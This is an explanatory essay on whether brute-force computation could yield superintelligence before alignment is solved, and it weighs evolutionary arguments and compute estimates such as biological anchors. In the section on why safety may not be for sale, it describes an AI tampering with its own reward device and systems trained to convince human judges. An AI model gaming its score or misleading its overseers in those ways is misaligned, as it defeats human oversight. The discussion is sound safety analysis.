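# Could superintelligence be built by brute-force computation before alignment is solved?

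## The claim, its parts and the terms needed to test it

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, and researchers disagree about whether building one would take a deep theory of intelligence. Brute force might be enough. The term means getting a result mainly by applying more computation to a general search or learning method, with little understanding of the solution it finds. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including where they cannot check its work. People who work on alignment worry that a developer could use brute force to build a superintelligence without knowing how to make it safe.

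The claim is that enough computing power could produce a superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, and that humans cannot avoid this problem by raising their own intelligence first. It has three parts, and any of them can be false while the others are true.

- Enough computation would suffice. This fails if a superintelligence requires some idea that no affordable amount of computing would turn up.
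- The computation will arrive before researchers solve alignment. This compares two dates, so it can fail even if computation suffices. The machines might be eighty years away and alignment thirty (illustrative figures).
- Human augmentation does not offer a way round. Augmentation means raising human intelligence by genetic, medical or electronic means, or by running human minds on computers. This part fails if smarter people could arrive early enough to do the alignment work.

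The last part has serious opponents. A footnote quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think humanity should not attempt technical alignment with its present abilities. They would first enhance humans, for example through brain emulation, and leave alignment to the people who result. A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that emulation requires knowledge of the brain's low-level parts but no theory of how cognition works. Emulation resembles brute force in this respect, but it belongs with augmentation because it produces a human mind.

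"Could" in this claim can mean anything from "no law of physics forbids it" to "a company might do it with next year's budget", and distinguishing these readings requires numerical estimates. Evidence for the weaker reading is often mistaken for evidence of the stronger one.

### Units of computation

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Writers often confuse the total with the rate, partly because many, including Bostrom, write "FLOPS" for the rate. By Bostrom's figures, Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer in September 2013, ran at 3.39 × 10^16 FLOP/s. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so Tianhe-2 would perform roughly 10^24 FLOP in a year of uninterrupted work at that rate.

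An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the factor by which algorithms have become more efficient since a chosen base year. For example, if a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and algorithms ten times as efficient as those of the base year, the effective compute is 10^26 FLOP.

### Three senses of "brute force"

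The oldest sense of brute force is exhaustive search, which means trying every candidate and keeping the best. Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a program could play perfect chess by working through the tree of possible moves. MIRI (2015), in an essay on its research approach, describes a far more general version. The program treats every possible computer program, up to some limit of complexity, as a hypothesis about its surroundings. It discards hypotheses that contradict its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and takes the actions they predict will score highest. In principle this handles any problem that comes with a score, but it requires an impossibly large amount of computation. There are about 2 × 10^90 different strings of 300 bits, which is less than forty characters of text, compared with an estimated 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe.

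Artificial evolution is a different method. It generates many variants, scores them, discards the poor ones, and varies the rest again. It examines only a tiny share of the possible candidates, and its results can be strange. MIRI recounts a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. One successful design did not use the board's capacitors, which a human engineer would have thought essential. Its circuit tracks acted as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit would have failed away from that computer, and a test on a simulated board without radio effects would not have exposed the weakness.

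Current AI fits a third sense, the training of large general models. Such a model contains billions of adjustable numbers or more. Developers choose its structure, its data and a score, such as how well it predicts the next word of a text. For each batch of data, the computer calculates which small change to every number would improve the score, then makes all the changes at once. Later stages of training score the model's attempts at tasks instead. Nobody writes the solution, and developers can explain little of what the model has learned. The term "brute force" fairly describes the result, but it understates how much developers know about making models learn.

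A conclusion about one sense of "brute force" does not carry over to the others. Exhaustive search is guaranteed to succeed eventually only because it tries every candidate, and training skips almost all of them. Natural evolution produced human intelligence, but that doesn't support the case for training, because evolution is a different process that needs a different amount of computation. Likewise, a proof that replaying evolution would take more computation than we could obtain would leave open how much training needs. Each trial in artificial evolution gives only the variant's score, whereas training also gives the direction in which to adjust each of the model's parameters.

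### Where the argument comes from

The case for raw computing power goes back at least to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) blamed AI's disappointing progress on computers that were about a million times too weak. He based this figure on an anchor, a known quantity (such as the computation a brain does) used to estimate how much computation AI would need. His anchor was human vision. He estimated that the visual system carries out about 10,000 simple operations per second, each over an entire image of a million pixels. A PDP-10, a research computer of the time, took 160 seconds to do one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He then reduced this gap by a factor of ten because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the image.

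His favourite comparison was flight. An aeroplane with a weak engine needs nearly perfect wings, but with enough power, he wrote, "a shingle will fly", and designers can improve the aerodynamics by learning from bad aeroplanes. He expected AI to develop the same way. Powerful computers would run clumsy programs that helped to improve themselves, and the result would match anything a theorist could design and arrive sooner. This was an early description of what writers now call an intelligence explosion, rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI.

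Moravec also asserted that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and merely impractical. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, called this "simply false" in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought existing computers might achieve it if programmed well enough. His best argument used Moravec's own figures, by which a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. If only power were missing, someone should have been able to demonstrate a machine that could see at that speed.

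The test works well for a single run of a known program, where it separates missing power from missing ideas. It works less well for discovery. Moravec had argued that faster machines would let researchers try rival schemes and learn from the results, which nobody can do when each image takes two days. McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase. Later history doesn't settle the disagreement, because the field gained both far faster hardware and better learning methods over the same decades.

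The argument then became the basis for forecasts. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, held that the performance of AI machines tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, combined estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends to make a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

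### Trading hardware against insight

*Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's later book, describes the trade-off between computing power and cleverness as an indifference curve, the economics term for a line joining equally good combinations. With hardware on one axis and software quality on the other, a curve might join all the combinations that play the board game Go equally well. For example, if some level of skill takes 10^26 FLOP of training with base-year algorithms, algorithms ten times as efficient would need 10^25 FLOP, and algorithms a hundred times as efficient would need 10^24. All three combinations lie on the same curve and have the same effective compute.

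Moravec and McCarthy can be read as disagreeing about the shape of such a curve for general intelligence. For Moravec, the curve slopes gently even for crude methods, so a large enough machine can make up for nearly any lack of insight. McCarthy suspected that the curve ends at some minimum level of understanding, below which more hardware doesn't help. We can't settle the disagreement with a curve drawn for Go, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

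In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks what follows for safety if the trade is possible. He argues that better hardware lowers the minimum skill needed to program a "seed AI", an early system able to improve its own design. Fast computers might also encourage brute-force techniques over ones that demand deep understanding. If such techniques lend themselves to looser designs that are harder to control, he says, then faster computers raise the risk in this way too. The reading-group notes leave out that condition and say that brute-force techniques, together with the lower need for understanding, "probably increase danger". Bostrom uses "probably" in a simpler argument, that faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and so leaves less time to work out how to control it.

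He adds that fast hardware progress makes a hardware overhang more likely. An overhang is existing computing power that could be used at once when a better algorithm appears, and it would speed up the transition. He tentatively concludes that faster hardware progress is undesirable on balance, but says that large enough risks from other sources could overturn this conclusion.

Bostrom's examples of brute force are genetic algorithms and other methods of artificial evolution, which generate candidates, evaluate them and discard the failures. Large trained models share the feature that troubled him, since their makers do not fully understand them. Whether that makes them harder to control is an open question that only evidence about trained models can settle. Bostrom also says that his book does not depend on a breakthrough being near. He gives a reason to fear cheap computation, but the claim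 that superintelligence could arrive before alignment is solved needs support from other sources.

### Why safety may not be for sale

More hardware can make up for a lack of insight when someone builds a system, but it isn't clear that it can when someone tries to make the system safe. MIRI illustrated the difference with a thought experiment in which someone has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, and wants to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. MIRI argued that even with that much computing power and such a simple goal, nobody would know what program to write.

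Exhaustive search does not help, because the program cannot inspect its hypotheses. It can use each one to predict what score a plan would earn, but it cannot look inside one to count the carbon atoms. It would need a model of the world in which it could identify diamond, and keep identifying it after discovering that atoms consist of smaller things. Rewarding the machine with a score instead causes a different failure. Unless the device that issues the score is indestructible, the highest-scoring plan is very likely to involve breaking into the device and altering it. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

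In the same essay, MIRI says that nobody could yet build a general intelligence by brute force either, so its distinction is not exactly between ability and safety. On this account, computation can bring success at tasks that have a reliable score. Many abilities have one, since a program passes its tests or fails them. Alignment by definition includes cases where people cannot check the work, and those cases have no reliable score.

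MIRI's argument is from 2015 and concerns systems that must pursue a goal reliably without supervision. Developers have since trained models on human ratings of their answers, and those models do much of what users intend, although nobody has located the relevant concepts inside them. Computation evidently produces some good behaviour where people can judge it. MIRI had already replied to this point in a note to the essay, which says that correct behaviour in a highly intelligent system will not always reduce to maximising a signal that a much less intelligent supervisor controls. Scalable oversight is a family of methods that try to extend that signal by having AI systems help humans judge work they could not judge alone. If it works, developers could use computing power to improve safety much as they use it to improve ability, and the asymmetry between the two would shrink.

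It makes sense to ask first whether computation could be enough even in principle, then how much it would take and when that much will exist. Those estimates should be checked against existing systems and adjusted for AI that speeds up AI research. The state of alignment comes next, including how AI might help solve it, so that the date when superintelligence could be built can be compared with the date when alignment might be solved. Human augmentation comes last because its value depends on how much time that comparison leaves.

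## Deciding whether computation alone could be enough in principle

Human intelligence arose without anyone designing it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) bases a two-premise argument on this fact.

- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
- Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

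"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that keeps people from using an ability they have, such as a war or a ban. Chalmers supports the conditional premise by arguing that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

He notes that one could resist the argument by saying that evolution might have needed a nonmechanical process, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He responds by inserting the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises. That makes the conditional easier to accept but the historical premise harder to establish, because it now rules out extraordinary luck as well as supernatural help. Biologists can show that evolution produced us, but our existence alone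 doesn't show whether that took extraordinary luck.

In 2010, Chalmers also thought the main bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. His argument supports the view that people will eventually build AI, but it doesn't show that a large enough computer would find the algorithms for them.

### Two arguments from evolution

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) treats these as two separate arguments. Both rest on the inference that, because evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was "non-hard" for evolution. If it is non-hard, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually develop human-level intelligence.

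The further premises of the argument from problem difficulty are that engineers would not find a task extremely difficult if it was not hard for blind evolution, and that they will accomplish any task that is not extremely difficult before too long. The argument from evolutionary algorithms has more specific further premises, which are that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all of evolution's selection on a human timescale, and that genetic algorithms run on them will produce similar results.

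Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms concerns brute force. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that it succeeds, because they estimate that simply repeating evolution would take more computing power than another century of Moore's law would supply. They turn instead to the argument from problem difficulty, but it depends on the skill of engineers, and they point out that confidence in that skill must rest on evidence other than evolution. Someone with enough confidence in engineers could leave evolution out of the argument.

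Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, give some grounds for the confidence. A civilisation with theories and plans can achieve fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission more easily than evolution can. If intelligent search generally has this advantage, then building intelligence is no harder than evolving it was. This supports the confidence only if intelligence was not hard to evolve.

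Training large models falls between the two arguments. Engineers supply the learning method and computation does the rest, so the argument from problem difficulty supports this approach only to the extent that engineers can find a good enough method.

Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed work on artificial evolution in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* and found no non-trivial software that had been evolved from scratch without human help. He counted software as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. One system needed 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and 6,057,200 for one that printed "I love all humans". He concluded that the problem was too computationally complex for the methods in use. His evidence counts against evolving program text by random variation, but it has little bearing on training, which follows a calculated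 direction of improvement at every step.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Bats evolved sonar, which suggests that sonar isn't extremely hard to evolve, since otherwise we wouldn't expect to find it on Earth. In his slides, Shulman warns against reasoning about intelligence in the same way, because only intelligent creatures can ask how hard intelligence is to evolve, and all of them live on planets where it did. Even if evolution needed so much luck that only one planet with life in 10^1000 produced human-level intelligence, the inhabitants of that planet would still observe that intelligence had evolved there.

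The argument that evolution produced intelligence on Earth, so producing it can't be that hard, overlooks an observation selection effect. If intelligence had evolved on only one planet, by luck, the same reasoning would sound just as good there. This test can detect the same error in other arguments.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a story about a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. You know all this, and you discover that your room number is between 1 and 10.

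Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, a chosen group such as "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings". Everyone has a room numbered 10 or lower if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred does if it landed tails. So if your room is numbered 10 or lower, the odds are 100 to 1 for heads, a probability of 100/101.

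Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before learning your room number, you would therefore think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning the number favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

SSA and SIA give very different answers about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence favours neither the hard nor the non-hard view, because every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. SIA multiplies the odds of the non-hard world by 10^1000, because that world contains 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favoured the hard world by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA would still be practically certain that intelligence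 is not hard to evolve. There is some limit on how easy it could be, since if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few observers would find themselves on an old planet with no sign of aliens.

Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that readers may object to drawing such strong empirical conclusions from almost no evidence. Those who object have to look at the details of what happened on Earth.

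### What other animals can show

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence and its precursors evolved once, among our own ancestors, so cases where similar abilities evolved independently count as evidence even under SSA. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. The line leading to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. These cases count against the view that getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain took extraordinary luck.

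These examples leave several gaps, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge. An octopus may think with algorithms that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can't be extended to other work. All these animals also inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and their common ancestor may have had some other lucky feature that nobody has noticed. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

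No other animal has closed the gap between crows and humans. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, conjecture that this gap reflects a real barrier. They propose that evolution had to make two exceptionally hard transitions to produce technological societies: the genetic code and symbolic language. In each, a code and something able to interpret it had to develop together, because neither is useful without the other. If they are right about language, crows and octopuses never reached the second of these transitions. The barrier might matter less for AI than it did for evolution, since developers can train a model on human language instead of waiting for language to emerge.

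Another, more ordinary explanation for our apparent uniqueness is that the first species to develop technology may crowd out its rivals, and humans have outlived every other hominid. We would then be alone even if human-level intelligence were easy to reach from an ape's brain.

### What the timing can show

Earth is about 4.54 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for somewhat more than another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this timing suggests intelligence is rare. We have no reason to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to be close to a planet's lifetime, so it is probably far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we should have appeared much earlier. It is therefore probably far longer, and we exist because we were lucky.

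*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) disputes the assumption that only improbable evolutionary steps could have delayed our arrival. It proposes that complex life had to wait for the planet to become suitable, so geology can explain why we arrived late without any appeal to luck. Innovations that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out or losing to the one that came first. The paper doesn't claim to refute Carter, only to offer a testable alternative. If this alternative holds up, there is much less reason to think that human intelligence was a fluke.

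Carter's model also limits how many lucky events there could have been. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as an essential step that is "against the odds within the allowed time". The economist Robin Hanson compares such steps to locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The sample includes only the rare people who open all five in time. In one of Hanson's examples, a successful person's times are 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The three hard locks take similar times, despite their very different averages, because anyone who spent more than an hour on a lock is excluded. The time left over after the last lock tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard one.

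The chance that a planet completes n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. If there are seven hard steps and Earth has 1.1 billion years of habitability left, about (4.54/5.64)^7, or 22 per cent, of the planets that complete all the steps while habitable do so as early as Earth did. Hanson's calculation gives 21 per cent. With hundreds of steps, the share would be practically zero. Under this model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step has happened in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged.

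The model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Among successful attempts, a lock that takes a million years to open on average would look just like the ten-hour lock. One nearly impossible step is enough to make a hard world, and the model allows one even after the split from chimpanzees.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect doesn't seriously weaken the evolutionary argument. The self-indication assumption removes the objection almost entirely, while under the self-sampling assumption the evidence is mixed, with perhaps moderate support for the view that intelligence was not hard to evolve. That seems a fair reading, but it defends only the premise that both arguments share. The premises about engineers and about computing power still need their own support.

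### Exhaustive search

A search that tries everything doesn't need luck or a smooth path of improvements. Leonid Levin described the standard version in 1973, for problems whose solutions a computer can check. Levin search runs all possible programs but gives more time to the short ones. In round k, it runs each program of length n, up to k bits, for 2^(k−n) steps. If none gives a correct answer, it starts the next round and doubles each program's time. If some n-bit program solves the problem in t steps, the search will find a solution after roughly 2^n × t steps.

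The factor 2^n grows very quickly. For a 100-bit program, which is about a dozen characters of text, it is about 1.3 × 10^30. Even if each run took only one operation, the supercomputer Tianhe-2 would need about 1.2 million years for that many runs. A computer a million times as fast would finish in a little over a year, but adding 20 bits to the program would cancel that gain.

Nobody knows the length of the shortest program for human-level intelligence. The human genome holds about 6 × 10^9 bits. If only one part in a million of that mattered for intelligence (an illustrative figure), the program would have 6,000 bits, and a brute-force search through programs of that length would take around 10^1806 runs.

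The same arithmetic applies to evolution. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth. Even 10^40 trials would be enough to test only every string of about 133 bits, so evolution can't have succeeded by exhaustive search. Either a blind process can reach intelligent brains through successive improvements, or luck played a part. A forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, models the second possibility by supposing that most of the complexity of intelligence sits in one "hard" module that appeared by chance. If the odds of that were one in 10^1000, equivalent to guessing about 3,300 bits correctly, no computer could repeat evolution's success by guessing, and a training method would work only if it could find a path of successive improvements where evolution had none.

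Levin search answers questions whose candidate answers can be tested. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an ideal agent for an unknown environment, and it works much like the general search program that MIRI described in 2015. Its hypotheses are programs, and it favors simple ones by giving an n-bit program a weight of 2^−n. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output.

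Hutter therefore defined a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. He proved that it does at least as well as any program within those limits that provably doesn't overestimate its own reward. AIXItl needs about 2^l × t steps for every action, plus an enormous search for proofs at the start.

In principle, a finite amount of computation could replace nearly all insight into how intelligence works, provided that a suitable program exists and someone supplies a test or reward that picks out intelligent behaviour. McCarthy suspected that some minimum of understanding is necessary, but for exhaustive search that minimum is very low.

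Chalmers argues that such a program exists because the brain appears to be a machine whose parts obey physical laws, and a computer could simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that we could then build artificial systems that use the same processes. This reply supports the possibility of AI in general, but not the case for brute force. If Penrose were right, there would be no such program to find, however many FLOP the search used. Chalmers thinks such objections fail, and few researchers share Penrose's view.

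Exhaustive search shows that computation could be enough if a suitable program exists, but not that the search is practical. For any plausible n, the search would take a finite but unachievable amount of computation. People sometimes assume that faster chips will be enough because the amount is finite, without estimating n. Whether a practical amount of computing could be enough depends on methods such as training, which may not succeed.

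### From human-level to superhuman ability

Evolution has never produced a superintelligence, so its record isn't direct evidence that one is possible. One of MIRI's key points is that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that evolution stopped at or near the upper limit of intelligence. Human brains also evolved under constraints unrelated to thinking, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy a body can spare.

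Intelligence greater than ours is possible, but a given method may not reach it. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, and neither is brain emulation, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. He expects machine learning to be extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm and train for longer. He then relies on an intelligence explosion to reach systems as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

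A simpler route is to run a system on faster hardware and make as many copies as the available computers can hold. For example, if a system does the work of one researcher, a thousand copies running at ten times human speed would do 10,000 years of research in one year. Whether that amounts to superintelligence depends on what the copies can do. Ten thousand years of work by an average mathematician might not produce a proof that takes exceptional insight, but the same amount of work by copies of the best mathematician very likely would. Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, but this doesn't mean a system would think millions of times faster than a person, because one step of thought may take a huge number of operations.

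The skull also limits the size of a human brain, while a developer can give a model ten times as much computing power by connecting more chips. How much more capable this makes the model is an empirical question, and the answer may vary from task to task.

The way a system learns can also limit it. A system that learns only by copying human work has no obvious reason to go far beyond the best of that work, but one that learns by trying to raise a score need not have that limit. The classic demonstration is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017. It learned Go from the rules and random play, without any human games. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win, and a search used those suggestions to look ahead. The search usually chose better moves than the network had suggested, so training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and the final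 result of each game. The improved network then made the search better.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a comparable network on games played by human experts. That network predicted the experts' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

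Go suits this method unusually well because its rules are exact, a simulated game takes very little computation, and the winner is always clear. Programming and formal mathematics share some of these features, because a computer can run tests and check proofs. A business strategy or a social policy may take years to show results, and people may still disagree about whether it worked. When human judges provide the score, their ability partly limits the system again. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, so a system trained on their judgements can exceed them to some extent. But once they can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, training rewards whatever convinces them.

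Even when a task has a clear score, programs can still take many years to go from human to superhuman ability. In Go, programs went from first beating a professional to beating nearly all of the best players within about a year and a half. In chess, a program first earned a master's rating in 1983, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

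## Estimating how much computation is needed and when it will exist

A forecast of when computers will be powerful enough for human-level AI combines an estimate of how much computation it requires with an estimate of how fast the available computation is growing. Nobody has built such a system, so forecasters can't measure the requirement directly and instead estimate it from biology. The usual reference points are the rate at which a brain computes, the total it computes while a person grows up, and the total that all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved. The evolutionary total is about 10^17 times the total for one person growing up. Depending on which reference point a forecaster uses, the estimated requirement can therefore be an amount that already exists or far more than the world could power.

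### The brain's rate

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used four methods to estimate the rate. One of them counts signals between neurons. A human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another. Each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average, and a computer might need 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal. Multiplying the lowest values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the highest gives 10^17. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that, with the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain.

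The brain's rate indicates that a computer able to run a human-level system would be modest in size by current standards. AI chips now perform very roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule of energy. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could perform 10^21 FLOP/s, which equals a million brains at Carlsmith's central figure. But developers must first train the system, and the brain's rate alone doesn't indicate how much training it would need.

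### One lifetime of learning

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that used biological anchors to estimate the compute needed to train a "transformative model", then used that estimate to forecast when one would arrive. A transformative model is a trained model whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model could fall well short of superintelligence, so even a perfect forecast of its arrival would not establish when superintelligence will arrive.

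Cotra's lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does from birth to age 32. That is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do about 10^24 FLOP. However, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarized the report in 2022 and gave about 10^27 FLOP as the result of plugging in the brain data, and about 10^28 FLOP as Cotra's median. To do 10^27 FLOP in 10^9 seconds, the brain would have to run at 10^18 FLOP/s, which is above Carlsmith's entire range.

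Cotra had reasons to set the requirement above the product. Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. A requirement close to the product would also have implied that a run the size of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had a substantial chance of producing transformative AI, when it plainly had no such chance. The 10^24 FLOP figure is an estimate of the computation a brain does, while 10^28 is a judgement about how much engineers would need. People who cite "the lifetime anchor" often don't say which figure they mean, and the two differ by a factor of 10,000.

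### All of evolution

Cotra calculated her evolution anchor by multiplying three numbers. Neurons appeared about a billion years ago, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds. She assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any given time, and that the average one had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm, running at 10^4 FLOP/s. The product is 10^41 FLOP. Using the unrounded 3.15 × 10^16 seconds gives about 3 × 10^41, a trivial difference on this scale. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists these inputs and reviews the objections to them. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the anchor at 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's inputs do not give that figure.

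Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012. They assumed there were 10^19 insects, each with the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, to get 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments add another three or four orders of magnitude, which brings the cost to about 10^10 FLOP/s. In the other direction, models that treat whole groups of neurons as units cost two or three orders of magnitude less than the simple model, or as little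 as 1 FLOP/s per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom wanted to run a billion years of evolution in a single year, so their computer would have to work 10^9 times faster than nature. Their inputs then give:

- Lower end: 10^25 neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s.
- Upper end: 10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOP/s.

The published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches the inputs given, but the lower end is a thousand times too low. A total of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP/s, or one operation every 17 minutes, and all the neuron models described use more than that.

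The correction strengthens their conclusion. They compared the range with the fastest supercomputer of the day, which ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and noted that ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century of Moore's law at that pace adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which would bring the supercomputer to 10^31 FLOP/s. That would be just about enough for the least demanding simulation in the printed range, but a thousand times too slow for the least demanding one in the corrected range.

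Multiplying the rate by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives a total of about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The lower end equals Cotra's figure before she rounded it. This match is partly luck, because Cotra's animals have far fewer neurons in total than Shulman and Bostrom's (a nematode has only about 300), but she allows more computation for each neuron.

An engineer might need far less than this. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. The same lethal mutations kept recurring, and selection often worked against better brains because they use more energy and take longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding this waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. Saving 25 would reduce the upper estimate to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is less than developers have already used on a single model. Saving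 only 5 would reduce it to 3 × 10^46. The savings are more uncertain than the computation attributed to neurons.

Other considerations could raise the estimate. Cotra counted only the computation done by neurons, but a simulation would also have to supply an environment for the animals. Ahuja and Schmidt collect several estimates of the computation this would take. Nuño Sempere's would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP or more, which is negligible next to 10^41. Simulating every molecule on Earth would take 10^60 FLOP. The anchor also assumes that evolution would succeed again on a second try, and Ege Erdil's correction for the selection effect raises the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude.

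Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between the computation evolution did and the computation needed to run something like it on a computer. The 10^60 figure is an estimate of the second, and only someone who thinks intelligence can't evolve in a simplified world needs to accept it. For their own estimate, they convert the solar energy that reaches Earth to FLOP at the efficiency of a human body. This gives an upper bound of 1.8 × 10^40 FLOP, within a factor of six of Cotra's figure. But most of that energy never passes through a nervous system, so the agreement only weakly supports her method.

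In 2022, Cotra moved the median date in her forecast from about 2050 to 2040. She had come to think that a model able to automate most AI research would be enough, and that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. Her reasons did not include a new estimate of how much computation evolution used.

### The anchors in between

Cotra gave her evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent and her lifetime anchor 5 per cent. Most of the weight, 65 per cent, went to three "neural network" anchors. These assume that a transformative model would do about as much computation as a brain for each second of experience, and they estimate how much experience it would need in training:

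training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate when a model is trained to predict the next word, but when it is trained to run a company, the results of a decision might take months to appear.

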